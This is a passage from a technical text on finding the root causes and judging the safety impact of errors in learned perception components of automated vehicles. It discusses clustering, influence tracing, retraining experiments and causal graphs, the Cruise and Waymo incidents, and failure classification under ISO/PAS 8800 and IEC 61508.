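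The root cause of the refusal therefore depends on who counts as a developer. For the AI company, it is how the company trained the model, while for the vehicle maker, it is the decision to let this model handle a command to stop, because that is the earliest thing the maker could have changed. The maker could have chosen another model, or used ordinary code to recognise the word "stop" and respond within a fixed time.

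## Finding the cause of an observed error

When a car drives past a stop sign, engineers may learn from its records within hours that the detector missed the sign. Finding out why takes longer, because the same miss could result from training images that lacked fog, a network that was too small or a faulty conversion to 8-bit numbers.

Inference faults are the easiest to confirm or rule out. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can replay the recorded frame through both the developers' version of the software and the car's. If only the car's version misses the sign, they can replace its parts one at a time, for example by restoring the 32-bit weights, until it detects the sign. If neither version misses it, a temporary bit flip or a late output becomes more likely. If both miss it, the cause is probably in the specification, the training data or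 the way the model was built, and replaying the frame cannot show which.

Investigators can then group the error with similar ones, trace it to particular training images, retrain the model without the suspected cause, or fit a causal graph.

### Grouping similar errors

A single missed sign could have many explanations, since the frame may be foggy, the sign half hidden and the camera tilted. If fifty missed signs have only fog in common, fog is the most likely cause. Such patterns are hard to spot by looking through thousands of images, so researchers have developed programs that sort the images into clusters.

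Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, present a method called HUDD, which sorts images by what the network responded to:

1. For each failed image, HUDD calculates how much each neuron contributed to the output. It divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer. The result for each layer is a table of numbers called a heatmap.
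2. It measures how far apart every two images are by taking the differences between their heatmaps, squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.
3. It merges the closest images into clusters and keeps the layer whose clusters are tightest.
4. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and decide what they have in common.

Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to a network that classifies a driver's gaze into eight directions. The network made 5,371 errors on 132,630 test images, and HUDD grouped these errors into 16 clusters. In one cluster, the drivers were looking straight ahead. The developers had not defined a class for this direction, which is a specification insufficiency. In other clusters, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions, and Fahmy and colleagues attribute these errors to an incomplete training set.

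HUDD can also reveal causes that nobody had listed. Two clusters from a network that recognises head positions contained faces showing white teeth, which were not visible in the training images.

The clusters greatly reduce the number of images an engineer has to inspect. For a network that recognises traffic signs, HUDD sorted 2,317 errors into 20 clusters, so an engineer who looks at five images from each inspects 100 images instead of 2,317.

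#### What a cluster identifies

HUDD's developers call the shared characteristic a root cause, but in the chain from root cause to hazard it is usually a triggering condition. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022), which builds on HUDD, treats "root cause" and "hazard-triggering event" as the same thing. A cluster of foggy images shows engineers that the detector fails in fog, but to find the fault's class they still have to read the data requirement and check whether the data collectors followed it.

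HUDD is also hard to apply to missed signs because it works backwards from an output, and a missed sign produces none. Engineers would have to choose a starting point, such as the stop-sign score at the position where the box should have been. Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD only on networks that always produce an output.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) presents an alternative, SAFE, that doesn't need the output. SAFE uses a general-purpose network trained on everyday photographs to convert each image that caused an error into numbers, then clusters images with similar numbers. It therefore groups images that look alike, regardless of what the failing network responded to in them.

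#### How well clustering works

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 versions of these methods. They added problems such as noise, blur and darkness to images, so they knew which problem each image had. They then measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that had its most common added problem, and coverage, the share of added problems that affected at least 90% of the images in some cluster.

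The version Attaoui and colleagues recommend, which resembles SAFE, reached an average purity of 94.3% and a coverage of 96.7%. Versions based on heatmaps generally did worse, and they suggest this is because heatmaps cannot capture problems that affect every pixel. Two blurred faces may end up in different clusters because one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes. Fog also affects the whole image, so HUDD might scatter the foggy stop signs across several clusters.

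Rare problems are harder to find. With the recommended version, coverage was 100% for problems that affected more than 18% of the failed images and 85% for rarer ones. No version did well on problems that affected less than 5% of the failed images. If snow caused the miss in 20 of 1,000 test frames with a missed sign, engineers may never see a snow cluster.

People also have to interpret the clusters correctly. In an experiment with SAFE, 19 doctoral students each looked at images from three clusters and chose the common characteristic from a list. They were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. With so few students, the decline could be due to chance, but showing more images did not improve accuracy. Choosing from a list is easier than coming up with an explanation unaided.

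The number of clusters is a poor measure of the number of faults. When researchers retrained the gaze network ten times on different splits of the data, SAFE found between 14 and 31 clusters. For a network that detects eyeglasses, HUDD found 14 clusters, but SAFE found two in every run. *CAFD* (2026) nevertheless uses a similar clustering method to estimate how many distinct faults a set of test images reveals. This count is useful for comparing test sets under the same settings, but a manufacturer should not report it as the number of faults in a detector.

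Newer methods use vision-language models to describe each failure in words and group the descriptions. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) applies this approach to recordings of deployed systems. It acknowledges that there is no single correct grouping and that the models can produce plausible but wrong explanations. People may find it harder to doubt a fluent explanation than an unlabelled cluster.

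### Tracing an error to training images

Clustering compares errors with one another. Another approach compares an error with the training set, to find the images that pushed the model towards the wrong output. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) estimate the influence of a training image $z$ on a test image $z'$ as follows:

$$\text{influence}(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z')$$

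Here $w_t$ is the copy of the weights that the developers saved at point $t$ during training, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that point. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ shows how the loss on an image changes when each weight changes. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning from $z$ also reduced the loss on $z'$. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative, and learning from $z$ increased the loss on $z'$. An engineer can sort the 52,000 training images by this number and look at the most harmful ones first.

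This works well when the harmful images are in the training data. If labellers marked a batch of faded stop signs as give-way signs, those images should rank high for a faded stop sign that the detector misread. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, demonstrated a related method on records of about 20,000 hospital patients. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. The model then wrongly predicted that many other children would return. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

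Koh and Liang's model was simple. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Road-sign detectors are deep networks, so a training image's high influence rank is a reason to check it but doesn't prove that it caused the error.

The method is also of limited use when the error comes from a gap in the training set, because it can only rank images that are already there. For the stop sign in dense fog, it might return images of empty foggy roads, from which the detector learned that a pale grey frame contains no sign. An engineer could guess from these that foggy images with signs are missing, but might also conclude that the empty roads caused the error and delete them, which could increase the number of false detections.

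### Changing one thing and retraining

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. But results vary with the random seed, so retraining with a different seed may make the error disappear even if nothing has been corrected.

Engineers therefore need to train many models with and without the suspected cause. These figures are invented:

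| Training set | Models that miss the sign |
|---|---|
| Original images | 14 of 20 |
| Original plus 2,000 clear images | 13 of 20 |
| Original plus 2,000 images in dense fog | 2 of 20 |

Of the models trained on the original images, 30% also detect the sign, so training a single new model can't establish the cause. A developer who had trained only one, with the foggy images, would probably have seen the error disappear and concluded that they had found the cause. The row with clear images shows that a larger training set alone makes little difference.

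The table still does not prove that the lack of foggy images caused the miss in the car, because the car's model came from one particular run. Imagine 100 runs in which the shares are the same as in the table. Without the foggy images, 70 models miss the sign, and with them, 10 do. Even if all 10 were among the original 70, the foggy images would have prevented the other 60 misses:

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.10}{0.70} \approx 0.86$$

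So there is at least an 86% probability that the foggy images would have prevented the miss in a model like the car's. This assumes that the shares are exact, but 20 runs give only rough estimates of them. At the least favourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals, the shares would be 46% and 32%, and the probability could be as low as about 31%. More runs would narrow these intervals but take more computing time.

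Using the same seed for both versions does not isolate the suspected cause, because adding images changes the order in which the network sees all the others. Jahangirova and colleagues found in 20-run comparisons that even a published correction may make no measurable difference.

Engineers should also keep the frame from the incident out of the training set. If they add it, the network may memorise it, and the error on that frame will disappear regardless of its cause. They also need other images of stop signs in fog to show that the detector has improved in fog generally.

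#### Why an improvement does not confirm the diagnosis

Fahmy and colleagues' experiments show why comparison runs are necessary. They retrained each network with new images that resembled the failures, which they selected using HUDD's clusters. For comparison, they also retrained each network with the same number of new images selected at random.

| Network | Accuracy before | With images chosen by HUDD | With random images |
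|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.30% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

HUDD's selection was better than random selection every time, but for traffic signs the gains were 11.4 and 11.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from having more images, so the 11.4-point gain alone doesn't show that HUDD found the causes of the errors. The two methods might still differ more on the particular errors in the clusters than they do in overall accuracy.

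Retraining is most useful for finding faults in data and model building, where engineers can change one setting at a time, but it does not find the earliest cause. For example, the collectors may have left out foggy images because the domain definition had no visibility range. Adding those images will remove the error, but under the stopping rule, the root cause is in the specification.

### Fitting a causal graph

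Retraining takes time, and engineers cannot rerun the weather. They may therefore try to infer causes from records the car has already made. The danger is that conditions tend to occur together. In one invented set of recordings, 80% of the rainy frames are dark but only 20% of the dry ones are. The detector misses 20% of signs in the dark and 2% in daylight, and rain makes no difference. The miss rates are then:

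$$\text{rain: } 0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.164$$
$$\text{dry: } 0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.056$$

The detector misses signs almost three times as often in rain, although rain has no effect. Engineers can discover this by comparing rainy and dry frames separately in the dark and in daylight. In general, if darkness $d$ is the only thing that affects both the rain in the recordings and the misses, the effect of making it rain is:

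$$P(\text{miss} \mid do(\text{rain})) = \sum_d P(\text{miss} \mid \text{rain}, d)\,P(d)$$

$do(\text{rain})$ means that someone makes it rain, rather than selecting frames in which it rained. A causal graph shows which conditions to hold fixed in such a calculation. Each condition is a node, and an arrow from one to another means the first directly affects the second. A program can build the graph from data by testing whether two conditions remain related after accounting for the others, and removing the connection between them if they don't.

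#### The NVIDIA study

Priyadershi and colleagues examined whether causal graphs and other explanation methods supply the evidence that safety engineers need. They derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a University of York guide to assuring machine learning. The criteria cover seven stages, from hazard identification to incident investigation. When engineers investigate an incident, a method should locate the fault, distinguish its root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known and help them update the safety argument.

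The researchers gave each of six methods two points for every criterion it satisfied, one for every criterion it partly satisfied and none for the rest. They scored the kind of output each method produces, not its accuracy. Causal graphs satisfied 16 criteria and partly satisfied the other three. In incident investigation, the best causal method outscored the best non-causal one by half of the available points.

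These scores depend on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "cause and effect" as requiring evidence about what happens when someone changes the cause, and acknowledge that other readings would favour no particular method. A graph would also receive full marks for having arrows even if all of them were wrong.

They then tried three of the six methods on an NVIDIA driving model that takes camera images, plans a path and writes a short reason for its action. They altered 1,996 real driving clips with brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors. Because they had made the alterations themselves, they knew the true cause of each change in the planned path.

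| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | Found a path from 3 of the 7 alterations to the change in driving |
| Direct comparison of altered and unaltered clips | Found an effect for all 7 |
| SHAP, which ranks features by influence | Placed the true alteration in its top five in 52.9% of matched silent failures |
| Program trained to diagnose the alteration from its effects | 30.4% correct |

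A silent failure here is a case where the planned path ended more than a metre from where it should have, but the written reason stayed the same. The diagnosis program was no more accurate than always naming the most common cause, which would have been right 30.8% of the time.

The causal graph included brightness, darkness and noise as causes. With a less strict statistical threshold it also included fog, but never motion blur, rain or blocked sensors. These three did affect the driving, so Priyadershi and colleagues attribute their absence to the statistical test, which performed poorly with small effects and sparse data.

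One clip shows how this could mislead an investigator. The car was slowly approaching a stop signal when added brightness changed its planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked the brightness eighth, behind features such as the shape of the path. The causal graph had a record of the researchers' change to the brightness, but the anomaly it had learned to detect pointed to a later symptom.

The direct comparison worked best because it was a controlled experiment. Manufacturers can run the same kind of experiment without fitting a graph, by adding fog to recorded clips and measuring what changes. They need the graph when they have only field recordings, but this study gives little reason to trust it in that case. Even a correct result would identify only a triggering condition, and manufacturers still wouldn't know whether the training data or the network was at fault.

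All four researchers work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the dataset and the driving model, though they say their scoring does not depend on any NVIDIA product. They did the scoring themselves, tested only one model and describe the trial as a proof of concept. They conclude that checking whether causal explanations are accurate remains an open problem, and their results support this.

### The Cruise crash

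Investigators of a real crash have only one event and whatever the car recorded. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause. Exponent's analysis came out in January 2024 with a law firm's report on the company's conduct. It found that the system had failed to determine where the pedestrian was after the impact and which part of the car had hit her. The system treated the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull the car over after side impacts. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

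The root cause of the car's failure to track the legs could be training data with too few images of people lying partly under a car, a fault in model building, or ordinary code that discarded a brief detection. Exponent's findings show what the system did but not which of these was the cause.

The decision to pull over is better classified as a specification fault. Moving out of traffic after a minor collision is sensible, but the car needed a requirement to stay where it was unless it could confirm that nobody was underneath. With that requirement, it would probably have stayed still even if it had lost track of the woman. Better images of legs might also have prevented this dragging, but they would not have helped with someone no camera could see.

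In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars because of their collision detection subsystem. The company said that a car with the new software would remain stationary in a similar crash. This describes how the car's response changed, but not why the old software had misjudged the collision or whether the part responsible was a learned component.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating reports that Waymo's driverless cars had passed stopped school buses. Waymo filed recall 25E084 that December for a software problem and told NHTSA that it had updated all affected cars by 17 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The defect could cause a car to slow or stop for a bus and then pass it while the bus's lights were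 flashing or its stop arm was extended, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

This describes an error and its consequence but not a root cause. The software may have stopped detecting the stop arm, which could point to a fault in the training data or model building. It may have had a rule that let the car continue after a pause, which would point to a fault in the specification. Or programmers may have made an ordinary coding mistake outside any learned component. The cars often slowed or stopped, which suggests that they had detected something, but they may not have recognised it as an active school bus.

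The update was also an unplanned test of Waymo's diagnosis. If it had removed the only cause, the incidents should have stopped. But the Austin school district reported five in November 2025 after software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess the remedy and find the causes of the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update.

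The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them occurred after it. Suppose NHTSA counted from the start of the school year in August 2025. The cars then had about three months of school traffic before the update and about nine months after it. With 20 incidents before and 30 after, the monthly rate would have halved. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, and the query is not a finding against the company.

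Retraining a detector might not have removed the cause of one incident after the update. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings on a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The weather was clear, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

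The remote assistant's answer was a human error. Under the stopping rule, investigators would also ask why the developers allowed one wrong answer to let the car proceed. If the car was not required to check the answer against its own cameras, the earliest cause the developers could have changed is in the specification of the whole system. This classification is tentative because the preliminary findings do not include what the assistant could see or whether the car's software had recognised the stop arms. The cause of the January incident could explain the other incidents only if remote assistants were involved in those too.

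### Whether analysts agree

The Cruise and Waymo cases leave enough open that two analysts could classify them differently. To measure agreement, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of cases that both analysts put in the same class, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each analyst puts 70% of errors under training data and 10% under each of the other three classes, they would agree on $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 52\%$ of errors by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is only $0.24/0.48 = 0.5$, because so much agreement is expected by chance.

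Studies of how consistently people classify faults in ordinary software have had mixed results. *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) found that people applied a common scheme fairly consistently to defects from code inspections. *Assuring Fault Classification Agreement* (Henningsson and Wohlin, 2004) had eight people classify 30 faults independently and found their agreement unsatisfactory. Agreement may well be worse for learned components, because inspecting a detector's weights reveals little about why it missed a sign, whereas the people in the first study could read the defective code.

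A lack of information makes the causes of AI incidents hard to find. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) classify cases from a public incident database by the system's goal, its method and the technical cause of the failure. They report that the goal is nearly always known and the method often is, but that outsiders seldom know the exact cause. Their scheme therefore lets analysts mark a cause as known or only potential. If two analysts both choose "training data" after reading the same news report, they may just be making the same guess.

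Jahangirova and colleagues found a different kind of disagreement in their study of fault benchmarks. Two teams had reproduced 34 of the same reported faults, apparently independently, but their faulty and corrected programs were not identical. Both teams had started from the same forum posts and code changes, so the differences came from how each team interpreted that material.

None of this work measures how often safety engineers agree on the root-cause class of an error in a learned component. Priyadershi and colleagues plan to have two or three outside raters score their 19 criteria and to downgrade any verdict that the raters dispute. A manufacturer could similarly have two investigators classify each of its own incidents separately before they discuss it. Where they disagree, the manufacturer should record both answers and the evidence that would decide between them, such as the original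 data requirement or 20 more training runs.

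## Which errors matter for safety

How dangerous an error is depends on its safety impact, which is what it can lead to at system level after other components have had the chance to correct it. If a detector misses a stop sign, for example, the car may be unaffected, brake late and hard, or enter a junction without stopping. Investigators can agree on how dangerous the miss was even if they disagree about why it happened.

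An error's root cause does not determine its safety impact. Suppose labellers marked a batch of faded stop signs as give-way signs, and the detector learned to do the same. On one journey it misreads three faded stop signs:

- One faces a side road, so the car would have ignored it anyway.
- Another is on the car's map, and the car stops because of the map.
- The last is too new to be on the map, and the car slows down but drives on into the path of a lorry.

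The same labelling mistake caused all three errors, but only one led to a collision. A shortage of foggy images, a flipped bit or a slow chip could also have led to that collision.

The root cause of an error gives a hint about its impact because it affects how long the error lasts. For example, a bit flip in a stored weight has a longer-lasting effect than one in an intermediate result. But even an error that lasts for fifty frames is harmless if it affects the reading of a traffic sign that does not apply to the car.

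### Clause 6.7.3 of ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 6.7.3, "Error classification based on the safety impact", starts on page 27 in ISO's table of contents. The next chapter starts on page 28, so the clause cannot be much longer than a page. The classes are in the paid text. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, says that clause 6 contains a first classification of AI errors and that an error's impact on safety determines whether the error is acceptable, but it does not list the classes.

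Hawkins quotes the specification's requirement that developers reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors". The phrase suggests a distinction between errors that can contribute to a hazard and errors that cannot, although Hawkins does not define it.

The specification's official abstract refers to undesired behaviour "at the vehicle level". The detector's developers therefore cannot classify a missed sign without knowing how the object database tracks signs, how many detections the decision component requires and whether the car has a map.

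### Forms of error and their context

Besides missing, inventing or misplacing a sign, a detector can give it the wrong label or report it late. Each of these errors can be harmless or dangerous:

| Error | Little or no impact | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | The sign faces a side road | The sign is on the planned path and the detector never reports it |
| Invented sign | It appears in one frame, and the car needs several | It appears in many frames on a fast road with traffic behind |
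| Misclassified sign | The car responds to both types of sign in the same way | The detector reports a stop sign as a speed limit |
| Misplaced sign | The sign still applies to the same lane | A sign for an exit seems to apply to the main carriageway |
| Late output | The car still has plenty of room to stop | The car is already too close to stop |

#### Speed and duration

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts needed to describe dangerous perception errors, because it does not define how long or how large an error must be to be dangerous. They introduce the "hazardous error pattern", which specifies the timing and size of the errors that lead to hazardous behaviour. One example is a limit on the total time a detector can lose an obstacle while the car approaches it.

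To find these patterns, analysts work backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the detector's errors. They first build a simple model of the road and the car's driving rules, then interrupt the braking in it to see which interruptions cause a collision. Next they use a more detailed model to find which detector errors would produce those interruptions. This gives an upper limit on how often each pattern may occur, which developers can use as a requirement.

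A rough analysis of the stop-sign car needs only its speed and braking. We assume the sign becomes visible at 80 metres, the car keeps its speed until the first detection, and one detection is enough to start braking. Gentle braking is 3 m/s² and hard braking is 6 m/s².

| Speed | Gentle stop still possible | Hard braking needed | Car overshoots the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Missed for up to 3.4 s | 3.4 to 4.6 s | More than 4.6 s |
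| 72 km/h | Missed for up to 0.7 s | 0.7 to 2.3 s | More than 2.3 s |

A miss that lasts two seconds is harmless at 50 km/h. At 72 km/h it forces the car to brake hard, which could lead to a rear-end collision, and at 90 km/h the car would go past the line.

Which missed detections matter also depends on the design of the car. If the object database keeps a sign after one detection, only the delay before that detection matters. If the car brakes only while the detector reports the sign, every later gap in detection matters too, and analysts have to add the gaps together.

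#### Conditions that cause errors and conditions that cause harm

Czarnecki and Kuwajima ask whether each condition in a scenario affects the input to the car's sensors, and whether it affects the harm that hazardous behaviour can do. A sticker on a stop sign affects only the input. A lorry hidden behind a building affects only the harm, because the camera cannot see it but the car can still hit it. Dense fog affects both, since it hides the sign from the camera and the car from crossing drivers. A detector's misses in fog are therefore more dangerous than the same number of misses caused by stickers, and testers should give them more weight.

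### What a driver can correct

A driver who is paying attention can correct many errors. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away, and contrasts it with a lane-keeping system that the driver supervises. A driver cannot hold the car in its lane against extreme steering, even with both hands on the wheel, so engineers limit how strongly the lane-keeping system can steer. The driver can usually correct the moderate errors that remain.

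The limiter makes errors less dangerous without making them less frequent, and it needs no complex perception. The stop-sign car could limit how hard it brakes for a sign that is not on its map. This would reduce the danger when the car falsely detects a sign, but the car would also need more distance to stop for a real sign missing from the map.

Relying on the driver can also lead engineers to underestimate how serious an error is. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). It uses these ratings to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or "quality management" (QM) if ordinary quality processes are enough. Some engineers assume that a component rated QM cannot cause serious harm.

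Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) dispute this with the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They rated its unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. But when they analysed the same feature under ISO 21448, they rated the hazard S2 for severity (severe or life-threatening injuries that people will probably survive) and C2 for controllability (people can normally avoid the harm). Those ratings are high enough for ISO 21448 to require an assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk is unacceptable and do not estimate it, so their example shows that a QM component can be dangerous but does not establish how dangerous this one is.

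Their QM rating also depends on exposure. In the ISO 26262 table they reproduce, a hazard rated S2 and C2 is QM only if exposure is low or very low. Medium exposure gives ASIL A, and high exposure gives ASIL B. If many drivers use roads that the system could mistake for a motorway, the QM rating may be wrong even under ISO 26262.

### A thousand missed signs

Suppose a manufacturer reviews 1,000 missed-sign errors from its test drives, counting each uninterrupted run of missed frames as one error. The figures are invented:

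| Missed signs | Number | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Do not apply to the car | 700 | None |
| Isolated misses that tracking corrects | 200 | None |
| Persistent errors that a map check catches | 80 | It stops because of the map |
| Persistent errors that nothing catches | 20 | It may enter the junction without stopping |

The developers add training images of signs on side roads, and the new detector no longer makes 500 of the 700 errors in the top row. This halves the total number of errors, but the car is just as dangerous because it still misses the same 20 signs with nothing to correct it. Eliminating ten of those 20 misses instead would cut the original error count by only 1% but halve the danger. The first improvement would probably raise mean average precision more if the test images included signs on side roads.

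The 80 errors that the map catches are more worrying than the 200 that tracking corrects, because the car relies entirely on the map to catch them. If the map check is unavailable for 10% of the driving time, about eight of the 80 will get through, and uncaught errors will rise from 20 to 28. The map may also be missing a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

To sort errors this way, testers have to know what the rest of the car would have done. They could replay the detector's recorded outputs through the tracking software, map check and decision component, once with each miss and once with it corrected. A person would still need to examine the cases where the car's response changed, because some of those changes would be harmless.

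### Safe and dangerous failures in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, classifies failures by their effect. A dangerous failure prevents a safety function from working when needed. A safe failure does not, although it may activate the function unnecessarily. For example, an emergency shut-off valve that sticks open has failed dangerously, while one that closes for no reason has failed safely. The standard also separates dangerous failures that an automatic test detects from those that stay undetected.

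The safe failure fraction combines these categories:

$$SFF = \frac{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

The $\lambda$ terms are the rates of safe failures ($S$), dangerous detected failures ($DD$) and dangerous undetected failures ($DU$). If a valve controller has 400 safe, 540 dangerous detected and 60 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, its safe failure fraction is 94%. Under the standard, this fraction and the amount of redundancy limit the safety integrity level that can be claimed for the hardware.

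The fraction can fall even when the detector improves. Of the 1,000 missed signs, 980 are either harmless or caught, which gives 98%. After the developers remove 500 harmless errors, the fraction drops to 480 out of 500, or 96%, although the detector makes fewer errors and is no more dangerous. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 reduces this problem by excluding from the calculation any failures that have no effect. Excluding the misses that have no effect on the car gives 80 out of 100, or 80%, both before and after the improvement.

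#### What carries over to a learned component

For any detector error, engineers can ask whether it could be dangerous and whether something would catch it in time. The rates and categories are harder to apply to other systems.

Engineers usually treat the failure rate of a hardware part as constant under stated conditions, but a detector's error rate changes with the route and the weather. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, suggest treating these changes like the effect of temperature on hardware, with a separate failure probability for each set of conditions.

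They also point out that IEC 61508 does not require developers to quantify the probability that software will fail. An annex to the standard describes how to estimate this probability from past use, but only for exactly the same software. Retraining changes a detector's weights, so the evidence from past use would no longer apply.

A learned component may also have no safe way to fail. Closing the valve makes a chemical plant safe, but braking for a stop sign that isn't there does not make a car safe on a fast road. Changing the confidence threshold does not help much, because reducing missed signs usually increases false detections.

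Detecting an error is useful only if the car still has time to respond. If a map check reveals a missed sign when the car is 10 metres away at 50 km/h, the car would have to brake at about 9.6 m/s² to stop in time, which is close to the limit on a dry road. On a wet road it would overshoot the stop line.

Yang and Wang use a related measure, diagnostic coverage, in arguing that their runtime monitor can act as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a test detects:

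$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures in the simulator, or about 94%. With so few failures, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. Both failures it missed were confident misclassifications, so it would catch a smaller share of failures on roads where such errors are more common.

### Isolated and persistent errors

Two detectors can both find stop signs in 95% of frames, as SR1 requires, and still differ greatly in how many signs they miss in every frame.

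Suppose, purely for illustration, that the car receives five frames of each sign and needs to detect it in only one. If a detector misses each frame independently with a probability of 5%, the probability that it misses all five is:

$$0.05^5 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

The car loses about three signs in 10 million. A detector that always misses the same 5% of signs, perhaps because they are faded, also misses 5% of frames, but with it the car loses one sign in 20, which is 160,000 times as many.

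Real detectors lie somewhere in between. If a share $q$ of signs is never detected and the detector misses each frame of the others independently with probability $r$, the share of lost signs is:

$$P(\text{lost}) = q + (1 - q)\,r^5$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.04$, the detector misses about 5% of frames and loses just over 1% of signs. Independent misses cause the loss of only about one sign in 10 million. Reducing $r$ to zero would therefore remove about four-fifths of the missed frames but make almost no difference to safety.

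The number of detections the car requires also matters. To avoid braking for signs that aren't there, the decision component might require detections in at least three of the five frames. The detector with independent misses would then lose about one sign in 860 instead of three in 10 million. The detector that never sees faded signs would still lose one in 20.

#### How to measure persistence

Counting misses by sign can distinguish these detectors even when they miss the same number of frames. Suppose the test set has 200 signs with five frames each, and both detectors miss 50 of the 1,000 frames. With independent misses, about 45 signs would have at least one missed frame, and probably none would be missed in all five. With persistent errors, ten signs would be missed in all five frames, and the other 190 would have no misses.

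Testers should therefore report how many signs the detector never finds and the longest run of misses for each sign. Developers can turn these measures into requirements, such as Burton's limit on consecutive errors. Burton also suggests requiring errors to be spread equally across classes of input, which would stop a detector from making all its errors on faded signs.

Persistence also limits what engineers can conclude from a general bound on a detector's error rate. Kaindl and Kramer propose using bounds of the following form to estimate the probability of a hazard:

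$$\text{Error}_{\text{true}}(h) \leq \text{Error}_{\text{emp}}(h) + f(H, D, \delta)$$

With a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the true error rate of a model $h$ is no higher than its measured error rate plus a margin that depends on the model family $H$, the training data $D$ and $\delta$. Kaindl and Kramer would use this bound in the hazard analysis and compare it with a tolerable hazard rate. But a bound of 5% per frame is consistent with missing three signs in 10 million or one in 20, depending on how strongly errors are correlated across frames. Engineers would need a bound for whole approaches to a sign instead of single frames. In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer also acknowledged that the bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors.

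### Errors that several sensors share

Engineers often rely on another sensor to correct a detector's error, which works only if the two seldom fail together. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. If only one sensor misses a pedestrian or detects one who is not there, the car still responds correctly.

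In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss zero, one and two of them respectively. To allow for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the probabilities of a miss as $1/1002$, $2/1002$ and $3/1002$. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many. The example is deliberately simple, and the paper describes its assumption of independence as a first analysis.

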